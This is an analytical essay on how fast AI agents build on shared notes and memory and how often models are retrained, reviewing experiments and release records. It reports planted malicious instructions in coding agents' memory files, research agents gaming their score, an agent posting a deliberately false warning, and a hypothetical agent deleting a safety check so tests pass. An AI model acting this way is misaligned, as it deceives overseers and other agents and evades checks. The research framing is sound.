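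Money is a crude measure of learning, but it puts training and use in the same unit. Counting steps instead can give a ratio in the billions if each token counts as one step of learning and each newly released model as one step of training. Ten agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce about 1.8 billion tokens in six weeks, which by this count exceeds the 1.2 billion in Pope's calculation for humans. But training a new model involves a very large number of adjustments to its weights, and most tokens involve no learning.

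### What agents work out and then lose

Pope claims that AI keeps what it learns, which is true of training but often false when a model is in use. An agent might spend four hours discovering that a payment system fails only when two customers pay in the same second. If it leaves no note, another agent that meets the same fault the next morning starts from nothing. This is the best point against Pope because it relies on the same kind of loss he describes in animals.

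How much do agents lose this way? Computing spent in use is not all learning. A chatbot that converts a recipe from cups to grams discovers nothing, and an agent that fixes a bug spends much of its time rereading code and applying what the weights already contain. Several agents may also discover the same thing separately. The loss, as a fraction of what training teaches, is roughly

loss = (*U*/*T*) × *f* × (1 − *k*)

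where *U* is computing spent in use, *T* is computing spent in training, *f* is the share of use that yields something new and reusable, and *k* is the share of those findings that somebody already saves. Nobody has measured *f* or *k*. With *U*/*T* at 0.5, close to Anthropic's upper limit for 2026, and *f* at 10%, agents that save nothing lose the equivalent of 5% of training. With the exaggerated ratio of 14, the loss comes to 140%. Saving all of it would somewhat more than double what training provides, while Pope's figures for humans allow a gain of many thousandfold.

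This formula assumes that an AI learns as much per dollar of computing in use as in training, which may be badly wrong. An agent at work encounters things that no training set contains, such as a company's private code or a fault that appeared yesterday. An agent's note is also more useful when more agents read it. If 500 other agents would each have spent four hours on the payment fault, one paragraph in a shared file saves 2,000 hours. Pope is right that AI has no billionfold imbalance in computing, but his ratio doesn't measure how useful the lost findings would have been to other agents.

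The size of the reserve also does not limit growth if each saved finding helps agents make new ones. Using up a reserve equal to half of current knowledge raises the total by 50% once, whereas growth of 5% a week, an illustrative rate, would double the total in about 14 weeks and multiply it by more than 12 in a year.

### Passing ideas on is only part of progress

Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He reads Pope as arguing that humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, that language models already resemble humans in this respect, and that AI will therefore not make a similar sudden leap. Byrnes replies that this argument covers only the generation and spread of ideas, and leaves out the selection and open-ended accumulation that progress also requires.

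An AI that only generates ideas and passes them on can keep up with human knowledge, and even add a little to it while people select which ideas to keep. Byrnes expects nonsense to pile up without those people, citing the misleading AI-made pictures that fill search results. If AI systems could generate, pass on and select ideas themselves, he thinks a group of them could go as far beyond present human knowledge as we have gone beyond that of ancient Egypt, and further.

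Selection can greatly affect how often new findings rest entirely on correct notes. Suppose agents write 100 notes, of which 80 are right, and each new finding relies on ten notes picked at random. The chance that all ten are right is about 11%. If a check removes 18 of the 20 wrong notes and none of the right ones, the chance rises to about 78%. Without the check, writing ten times as many notes of the same quality would leave the chance at about 11%.

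Selection can work by new evidence or by judging whether an idea makes sense, and Byrnes thinks Pope neglects judgement. Natural selection involves no understanding and relies wholly on evidence about which variants' carriers survive. Mathematicians can make progress without new evidence. A group of them shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas fit together.

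Computers can supply a perfect judge in some fields. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can do the same for an AI that is learning mathematics. No such judge exists for law, military strategy or running a business. Pope says an AI can teach itself only if it is better at recognising good answers in a field than at producing them. It can then write many answers, score them and train on the best. Byrnes accepts this as part of the explanation but says that people's judgement also improves with practice, even where nobody can give them the right answer.

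Pope and Byrnes therefore disagree about what would hold AI back. Pope expects an AI to have trouble extending its abilities to a new field without gathering data there. Byrnes thinks it is nonsense to measure an AI's progress by counting its new datasets. He compares evidence to fuel, and judgement to the engine and steering wheel, because a scientist needs judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. Published papers may also already contain useful data that nobody has analysed well.

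He also considers the cynical objection that the fields without a clear test of success are the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thinks there is some truth in this but that it is much too strong. The objection has some practical relevance for agents that share notes. Software tests can reject a bad fix within seconds, while a mistaken note about what customers want might mislead agents for months before anyone notices.

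In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could accumulate knowledge only in training or within the limited text they can read at once. Shared stores give them a third place to accumulate it. He also rejects the idea that the human leap was a single event that ended once culture began. People are still generating, selecting and building on ideas, and he expects the next 100,000 years to bring greater surprises than the last 100,000.

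### What evolution can still tell us

Pope concludes that nobody should refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop, which is a stronger claim than calling it weak evidence. Mowshowitz answers with an imaginary history in which human ability rose gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as they could. Most of us would find that history reassuring about AI. He argues that if it would have lowered our estimate of the danger, our actual history must raise it at least a little.

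Pope can reply that we know why humans leapt ahead, and that the cause is absent from AI. But someone who is 80% sure of Pope's explanation should still treat human evolution as some evidence about AI, because there is a 20% chance the explanation is wrong. Kulveit's objections to Pope's history are a reason not to be much surer than that. Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability more to the accumulated store of things to learn from than to any change in the brain. Mowshowitz argues that if this is right, AI systems that accumulate knowledge might become broader in the same way.

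One commenter on Pope's essay accepts his account of how modern human behaviour first appeared but asks why ability jumped again once enough such people lived together. Another points to the scientific revolution. Many older customs worked although nobody knew why, but science required at least some people to understand what they were doing. The second commenter suggests that AI may reach a similar threshold of understanding, after which everything on the internet becomes much more useful to it. AI would have all of human culture to draw on at that point, whereas early humans had almost none when they crossed their threshold. The reserve here is the human knowledge that AI systems have read but can't yet fully use.

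The commenter imagines giving copies of himself at age 12 a thousand years to read the whole internet. They would probably produce little of value. Copies of him at 19 might also fail, but would have some chance of producing something extremely useful, because by then he was better at judging what to read and how to combine it.

Someone who replied to this comment doubts that the change would be sudden. If developers already use existing models to filter and write training data, each new model gets some of the benefit in advance. They add that moderately intelligent people who understand scientific reasoning can use it well, so an AI that comes to understand it wouldn't necessarily become superhuman.

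Comparing the computing used to run models with the computing used to train them can't settle this dispute, because people built up that knowledge long before any AI company existed. A single model could also begin to exploit it during training, without help from other agents. A shared store would add to the effect, because once one agent had connected two neglected papers and written down what followed, no later agent would need to repeat that work.

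## How fast AI agents build on each other's knowledge

When one agent connects two neglected papers, later agents benefit only if they come across a correct and usable record of the connection. This takes several steps, and researchers have observed failures at each one.

### How a finding reaches another agent

Suppose an agent that handles refunds for a shop discovers that one bank rejects any amount without exactly two decimal places. The agent corrects the format and the refund goes through. A program, another agent, or the same agent reviewing the job must then decide whether the discovery is worth keeping. If it is, the agent writes it to the shared store. A week later, a different agent handling a refund for the same bank finds the note and gets the format right the first time. If that agent then improves the note, the store has all three of Byrnes's ingredients.

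The losses at these steps multiply:

share of findings that help = (share the check keeps) × (share the note records usably) × (share a later agent finds) × (share it applies correctly)

If each factor is 90%, about two-thirds of findings help somebody. If agents find the right note only a quarter of the time and the other factors stay at 90%, the share falls to 18%.

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes software that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose which six entries to show the agent before the task was known. The agent saw the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where it was stored, or about a quarter. A bigger store doesn't fix this. In another of Lorica's examples, an older model saved 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. Its files contained plans and tested rules, and left out what the model could see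 anyway.

Agents can lose facts when several of them write at once. Agents that updated one shared table of contract terms overwrote each other's work and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed. They kept all 57 when they used a separate page for each contract and word-for-word quotations.

Notes also go out of date. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines an agent that kept all its knowledge in a directory while it worked through unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Across seven runs, it wrote 4,786 scripts. Stale material from earlier tasks sometimes hurt its performance on later ones until the researchers repaired the memory. Other notes are wrong from the start. Lorica mentions an agent that kept going the wrong way because of a mistaken note about a location, until an offline review caught the error.

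A weak check can also let malicious instructions into an agent's memory. In *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Shivam reports on tests of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Malicious instructions that researchers had planted in the agents' memory files influenced later sessions. The researchers found it difficult to trick the agents into writing such instructions themselves, so the checks had some effect, but they did little once the instructions were in the files.

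### What would count as accumulation

A group of agents can succeed more often than a single agent just because it makes more attempts, even if the agents learn nothing from each other. If one agent solves a problem 10% of the time, then 20 agents working separately have an 88% chance that at least one of them solves it. A group of 20 with a shared store of notes that also succeeds 88% of the time has therefore gained nothing from the store. A fair comparison uses the same number of agents without a shared store and gives them the same total computing, including what the first group uses to check, write and read notes.

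Beating that control shows that sharing helps, but the agents might all be copying one good answer. Knowledge accumulates only if later agents improve on what they inherited, so performance should rise from one generation of agents to the next. It also matters whether the group gets better at new tasks, since looking up a stored answer to an old task takes little skill.

Early experiments compared ways of connecting agents rather than how fast agents build on each other's knowledge. In 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models, far weaker than today's, play Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones. Groups whose members were only partly connected innovated more than groups in which every member saw everything.

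### Eight agents and a 300-character note

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the player has first set the dials to match two of the lamps and made one further move. A player gets 13 to 60 moves per life and earns up to five marks for progress. Each life starts from a different arrangement, so players can reuse the rules they learn but not a memorised route.

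In the main experiment, eight agents played in a chain, one life each. Each agent saw the note its predecessor left, played, and wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared these chains with agents that received no note, with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything, and with agents that received a 300-character statement of the rules.

| Model | No note | Chain of notes | One agent with full memory | Told the rules |
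|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

The scores are average marks out of five, taken over lives 5 to 8 for the chains and the agent with memory. Liu ran the last model on only 31 of the worlds.

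The chains come close to passing the test. An agent with an inherited note scored 0.6 to 1.9 marks more than an agent with none, and the only extra computing was for reading and writing 300 characters, which takes little. But for all six models, a single agent that remembered everything did better than the chain. After eight generations, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, or after 2.5 to 3 lives for two of the models. People seem to lose less when they pass knowledge on. In an earlier experiment that Liu followed, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals who could play as many lives as they liked.

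Why do the agents lose so much? Liu ran two more kinds of chain to find out. In one, each new agent read the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, agents played from a 300-character note as before, but whoever wrote the note could consult the complete record. Call the average scores *M* for the agent with memory, *F* for the chain with full records, *C* for the chain whose writers saw the records, and *R* for the ordinary chain. The total loss then splits into three parts:

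*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the numbers are

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Replacing one agent with another did not lower the score, because a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had been there throughout. Shortening the record to 300 characters once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. The largest loss, 1.82 marks, came from writing each summary from the previous one.

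Liu's explanation is that notes record conclusions, but some rules take several lives to see. An agent might notice a lamp blinking shortly before the game stops, make nothing of it and leave it out of its note. The next agent might see the lamp blink in different circumstances. The two observations would reveal the rule only if combined, but no agent ever has both.

Better instructions for writing the note barely helped. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note raised its score on those ten worlds from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped much more, increasing the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody has explained yet.

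The practical lesson for a company with many agents is to keep the raw logs. Pooling them may also speed up learning, although Liu did not test this. If a new agent can learn as much from a record as from its own experience, eight agents could play at the same time and pool their records, collecting eight lives of experience in the time of one. They would learn less per life than the single agent, since none could use the others' findings to decide what to try next.

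### Old puzzles and new ones

Liu's agents faced the same rules in every life, whereas *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested separately whether memory helps with old problems and whether it helps with new ones. Its puzzles come from ARC, a test in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The learner meets 25 rules, each of which comes back eight times with a fresh grid. It is penalised one point for a wrong answer, one for looking at a worked example, and 16 for failing the puzzle. The researchers then freeze the learner and test it on new grids for the old rules and on 100 rules it has never met.

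The control is the same learner with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If the control spends *U*₀ points on average and the learner with memory spends *U*, the saving is (*U*₀ − *U*)/*U*₀. For example, going from 8 points to 6 is a saving of 25%.

| Learner | What it keeps | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | its own notes | 12% (−3 to 27) | 0% (−11 to 10) |
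| GLM-5.3 Flash | its own notes, with expert instructions | 74% (64 to 84) | 7% (−2 to 16) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | worked examples, saved automatically | 44% (34 to 57) | −2% (−11 to 6) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | tested programs, saved automatically | 81% (59 to 100) | 5% (−6 to 14) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | tested programs, saved automatically | 65% (46 to 86) | 3% (−2 to 9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% (48 to 67) | 29% (23 to 35) |

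The brackets give 95% intervals. When GLM-5.3 Flash could take notes as it liked, its saving was so small that the true figure could be zero, and it did worse than a simple routine that replayed old examples. It did far better when the researchers told it to write, test and store one program for each rule. On new rules, no kind of note or program gave a clear saving, but training did.

In that last result, the smaller model was copying a stronger one, so it doesn't show agents of equal ability building on each other's knowledge. It does suggest a limit on what notes can do. An agent can learn from a note how to handle a problem that has come up before, but getting better at unfamiliar problems may still require changing the weights. If this holds for stronger models, most of what agents accumulate between trainings will be know-how about particular systems and customers. That can still matter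 a lot, because much of the work in any company is recurring problems.

Lenton and colleagues also let one learner serve two or four users at once and learn from all of them. According to Lorica, the trained model's success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62% with two users, partly because it learned to use the agent software properly. But two users produce twice as many games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of experience or computing.

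Lorica's article also draws on Anthropic's research on agent memory, which mainly compared ways of using a memory store, rather than agents with and without one. For instance, more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. Lorica also describes an experiment in which agents answered questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents. Agents with a structured wiki met 87% of the marking criteria, compared with 73% for agents that could only search. Maintaining the wiki takes computing power, and such structures can grow larger than the documents they summarise.

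Companies that sell memory systems also report gains. Anthropic measured a 39% improvement on an internal search test when it combined its memory tool with a feature that clears old material from the agent's view, so it is unclear how much the memory tool contributed. Shivam reports that Microsoft's agents improved by about 5% on two benchmarks when they could save procedures that had worked. Neither figure measures whether a second generation of agents improved on the first.

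### Small models that check and teach each other

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) introduces POLIS, a system in which four small language models learn from one another. A program generates problems near the limit of the group's ability, and each model proposes a solution. A solution survives only if every other model accepts it. The models then rank the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 accepted solutions have accumulated, POLIS automatically retrains the models on them.

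Zhuang tested the models on school and competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, ending 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best method that trains a model only on its own output. Some of the larger percentage improvements reflect very small gains. Zhuang reports a 63% relative improvement for the smallest model on a 2024 mathematics competition, but its score rose from 3.0% to 4.9%, which is about half a problem out of 30.

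The four models averaged 41.5 points at the start and 54.8 with the full POLIS system. Without the final training step, they averaged 45.5, so less than a third of the gain remained when their weights didn't change. Without the common memory, they averaged 49.6. Without the check by other models, the average fell to 37.8, below the starting score, so sharing unchecked answers was worse than not sharing.

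In POLIS, a group of models beat models that learned alone, but Zhuang does not report giving both the same amount of computing. The number of judgments needed to check solutions also grows quickly with the size of the group. If *n* models each propose a solution to a problem and judge everyone else's, that problem requires *n*(*n* − 1) judgments, which is 12 for four models and 249,500 for 500.

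Requiring all judges to agree would also fail in a large population. If each judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time, and the judges err independently, three judges all accept it 86% of the time, but 20 judges do so only 36% of the time. With 499 judges, almost no correct solutions would be accepted. A large population therefore needs a smaller panel, whose reliability depends heavily on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Three judges who each miss 30% of errors will together accept 2.7% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they are copies that all miss the same ones. Zhuang used different models partly for this reason, and mixed groups improved faster and ended up higher than uniform ones. A company that runs 500 copies of one model doesn't have this protection against shared mistakes.

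### Artificial societies and invented languages

*TerraLingua* (2026) starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and gives them no task. They must find food, can have offspring and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. In one version of the experiment, agents can write texts but none can read them, which is the control needed to show that knowledge accumulates.

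Populations that could read the texts lasted 1,671 steps on average, while those that could not lasted 2,251, about a third longer. The shared store therefore did not help populations survive and may have hurt them. The paper suggests that agents with nothing to read had less to cope with. Reading also led agents to cooperate more, fight less, and write more texts, an average of 5.3 each instead of 3.3.

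Later texts built on earlier ones. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a formal scheme for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of the food. A Claude model worked out which texts descended from which by looking at what each author had seen. This is good evidence that agents elaborated on earlier texts, but it doesn't show that the plans improved, because nobody scored them by how well they fed the population. The store also accepted texts without checking them. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it meant to keep the others away.

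*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents develop a private language. Two agents have to treat a sick alien, but one sees the symptoms and the other has the manual, and every character they send uses up time. With a generous character limit, they write plain English and usually succeed. With a limit of 150 characters, they mostly fail. Pairs that can discuss each case afterwards and agree on abbreviations do better, though most of their attempts still fail. Some of these pairs developed codes such as "@L12gA", which stands for an instruction about playing a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds.

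After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that sees the symptoms. The newcomer could read the last 0, 1, 5 or 10 rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair agreed on what the codes meant. The more rounds it had read, the better the new pair did. Results differed widely between languages. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents succeeded in 85% of rounds without a replacement and 97% with one, while a pair of Opus 4.7 agents succeeded in 94% without a replacement and 55% with one. Newcomers also asked questions when a code puzzled them, which they couldn't do with a file of notes.

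The weaker model Llama-3.3-70B never developed a code of its own, but it learned to use some of the codes Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. So an agent can learn from a record an ability it could not have developed itself, which is a necessary part of accumulation. The experiment ended after one replacement. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which seems fair if it isn't taken to mean that the newcomers improved the language.

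### Search histories and a research forum

In *Dream-RSI*, a Google project, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agents' past work to plan new work. Their agents look for better solutions to technical problems by trying something, scoring it and then deciding whether to develop it or start afresh. All attempts go into a branching record. Between rounds, an agent rewrites the program that selects which branches to pursue, then replays the old record to see how the new version would have done. Replay takes little computation because the record already contains the scores, but it can't show what unexplored branches would have produced.

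Zheng and colleagues mainly compare a version of their system that learns from its history with one that uses a fixed strategy. On four problems about speeding up code for graphics chips, the version that learned reached similar results with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts on two, and produced code 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast on the other two. On a statistics problem, it used up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than a rival system. These comparisons are better controlled than most because they use the same agents, the same scoring and the same limit on attempts in each round. But counting attempts leaves out the computing used to rewrite the strategy. The version with the fixed strategy also has a shared history, so the experiment tests only the effect of using that history to rewrite the strategy. The system also improved the agent software itself, which raised a benchmark score by more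 than 8 points, but Zheng and colleagues skipped the fixed-strategy comparison there because it would have cost over $100,000.

Anthropic gave nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model a research problem in AI alignment, each with its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and common storage. The problem was how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A remote server scored their ideas by how much of the gap they closed:

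share of gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

The Decoder reports that the nine copies beat a team of human researchers, but that the gains vanished in production. This is probably the closest published experiment to the situation that worries writers on AI risk, in which capable agents work in parallel on open research. The win over the human team doesn't show that the forum helped, though, because the agents differed from the people in many other ways. Testing the forum's effect would require a comparison with nine copies that had the same computing power but no forum.

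The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic made this worse by letting them submit as often as they liked. A limit suppressed the tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A forum can spread such a trick as easily as a real method, since both come with a high score.

### Whether the gains continue

On average, Liu's chains were still scoring higher at the eighth life, but their notes had stopped improving by then. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of a world's rules recorded correctly in the notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and stayed there.

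Two of Liu's other figures explain why. A rule that one note states correctly is still correct in the next 89% of the time, and a rule that is missing from one note turns up in the next 14% of the time. If we ignore the few rules that notes state wrongly, and *p* is the share stated correctly, the next note will have

0.89*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*)

The share of rules in the note, *p*, stops changing when 0.11*p* = 0.14(1 − *p*), which is at 56%. Starting from 30%, it reaches 48% by the fifth note, close to what Liu observed. The chain stops improving for the same reason as a human group that forgets techniques as fast as it invents them, and running it for 800 generations instead of eight would not get it past 56%. If missing rules turned up twice as often, the plateau would rise to 72%. On gpt-6.1-sol's hardest worlds, giving the writer the full record roughly doubled how often missing rules turned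 up.

POLIS improved steadily over its rounds and then levelled off. Zhuang warns that training every model on the same shared answers can make them more alike and use up the variety that produced the gains. On two of the four chip problems in Dream-RSI, agents that learned from past searches reached about the same final result sooner.

Most of these tests, however, limit how much there is to learn. Liu's worlds have five to eight rules each, and an agent that knows them all has nothing left to find. Agents that level off there might not level off in software or science, where solving one problem usually exposes another. TerraLingua has no such limit, but it doesn't measure ability. To settle whether agents level off when there is always more to learn, an experiment would need a task with no natural end and a reliable score, such as making a large program run faster. It would also have to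 last for hundreds of generations and include a comparison group without a store. No study here meets all of these conditions.

Generations of agents can be very short. If agents finish a job every half hour and the next agents start from their notes, 48 generations pass in a day. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, takes 1,200 years. But nearly all the gains in Liu's notes came in the first five generations. How fast agents accumulate knowledge depends much more on what each generation adds and loses than on how short the generations are.

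### Tasks that come with an answer key

All of these experiments except TerraLingua check automatically whether the agents succeeded. The ARC puzzles have one right answer, Liu's worlds award marks, the chip code either runs faster or doesn't, and the alien recovers or dies (as judged by a language model that was correct on about 96% of test cases). Success in work such as hiring or negotiation can't be checked so quickly. Given what happened to POLIS without its check, we should expect knowledge to accumulate much more slowly in such work, and possibly to decline.

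In other ways the experiments probably underestimate agents. Liu used invented, meaningless names so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training, and the ARC puzzles also require almost no prior knowledge. Real agents know a lot about software and business before they consult the store. They can also write far more than 300 characters, and some can consult the full logs. Several of the studies used small or cheap models, and in Liu's worlds the two strongest models gained nearly twice as much from their notes as the next best.

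Software engineering has automatic tests that take little effort to run, a large supply of readable code, and problems that recur in slightly different forms, so if agents accumulate knowledge quickly in any field, they should do so in this one. But a test suite checks only what its developers thought to test. If an agent makes the tests pass by deleting a slow safety check, the test results will make the change look like an improvement worth sharing.

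## How often models are retrained

Documented kinds of retraining take from about five hours to many months. If agents share a trick, such as deleting a slow safety check, the developer's next chance to train against it may therefore come the same day or most of a year later.

### What each kind changes

Training a new base model takes the most work because the developer starts from random weights. None of the old model's alignment training carries over, so the developer has to repeat that training but can reuse the examples.

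A new round of post-training starts from existing weights, so a developer can improve a model without training a new base. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, built versions 2 and 2.5 of its Composer model on the same base, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Version 2.5 worked better on long tasks and communicated better. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, which 9to5Mac describes as aimed at ChatGPT's "cringe" tone, was probably also the result of new post-training, since a change of tone requires no new knowledge. Most such rounds probably include some alignment training, but a developer could run one that only rewards correct code.

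Some updates are smaller still. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way using examples they choose, so the training may have nothing to do with alignment. A developer can also make frequent small changes to all the weights, based on users' reactions to the model.

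| Kind of retraining | What it changes | How long it takes | Does it include alignment training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Everything, from random weights | Three months or more, plus post-training | Yes, from the beginning |
| New post-training on an old base | Existing weights | Companies rarely publish this | Usually some |
| Small updates from user data | Existing weights, slightly | About five hours at Cursor | Only as far as users' reactions reward the intended behaviour |
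| LoRA | A small set of added weights | Much less than a new base | Only if whoever runs it includes some |

### The record of releases

Companies announce model releases but seldom say when they train the models. OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5 have come about two months apart.

| Release | Date | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
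| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The first six gaps average 65 days. Adding the last row, whose date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), raises the average to 67 days.

The table shows a 126-day gap only because the list omits GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Including it lowers the average gap to 58 days. 9to5Mac also mentions GPT-5.3 Instant, small versions of GPT-5.4, a restricted cybersecurity version and GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-6.1 Sol was out by 2 October 2026, when OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) linked to its launch. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, followed on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'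 cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI therefore made at least 14 releases in the 467 days after GPT-5, or one every 33 days on average.

Anthropic's record looks similar. Claude Fable 5, whose launch Ata (2026) reported in *Anthropic just released its most powerful AI model yet*, came out on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 69 days after that. The gaps average about 77 days, but there are only two, so the average could easily change.

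Anthropic also sells cheaper models. It announced Sonnet 5 on 30 June (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), and by November it was recommending Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for everyday work (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). Counting these models, Anthropic made at least six releases in the five months after Fable 5, or about one every 25 days. But a new Fable doesn't improve an agent that runs on Sonnet, so for any one group of agents, the time between releases in its own model line matters more.

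### Why a release date is only a rough guide

Counting product names can overstate how often models are retrained, because two products can share one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is open only to customers Anthropic has approved.

Release dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with training. OpenAI staggered the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The table omits GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI trained but did not release because it did not reliably stay within the limits of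 what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Companies also prepare several models at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant two days before GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it must have been working on both at the same time. A company can therefore release models often even if each one comes out long after its training data closes. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, each 150 days after its data closes. If agents discover a trick the day after one model's data closes, the next model's data closes about 60 days later, and that model comes out 150 days after that. The first model that could have learned from the trick therefore arrives about 210 days after the discovery.

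Releasing a new model does not remove the older one. OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 Cyber on the same day it released the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Agents may keep using old weights for months after a corrected model is available.

### How long a large training run lasts

Some of the lag comes from pretraining. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by about 40% a year since 2020. For a wider set of notable AI models going back to 2010, it finds growth of about 20% a year.

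Epoch AI expects this to stop at about nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved methods and chips and start later. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date. If it lasts *L* years, it starts *L* years before that date and uses the methods and chips of the time. If progress multiplies the useful training that a dollar buys by *e*ᵍ each year, the total useful training is proportional to

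*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. In Epoch AI's estimates, better algorithms triple the value of computing each year and better chips multiply it by 1.35, which makes about 4.05 together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is about 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is that training times will reach this limit in May 2027, although its range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

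If the trend in training run length reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, it was a little over seven months in late 2026. OpenAI makes about three main releases in that time. Unless its runs are much shorter than the trend, it must be training several base models in parallel or using one base model for several releases. Companies often don't disclose whether they reuse a base model, but reuse seems likely for many minor version releases.

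### Whether training from scratch limits the pace

Davidson considers a more extreme situation, in which AI systems do all AI research and each improvement helps them find the next. He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress without preventing it. Some people doubt that progress could accelerate quickly in this situation, because every new generation would still need months of training.

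His argument starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He stresses that the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A developer can achieve this by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, in half the time. The cycle then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining makes a large difference in the extreme case where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, because two are then needed.

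Davidson also built a simple simulation in which algorithms become twice as efficient every month. On his middle settings, software improves without limit after about 5 months if no retraining is needed, though in reality it would reach some other limit first. Retraining extends this to about 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and to 10 months if it lasts 30. The delay is much more than 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs, whereas the first calculation assumes developers gradually shorten them beforehand.

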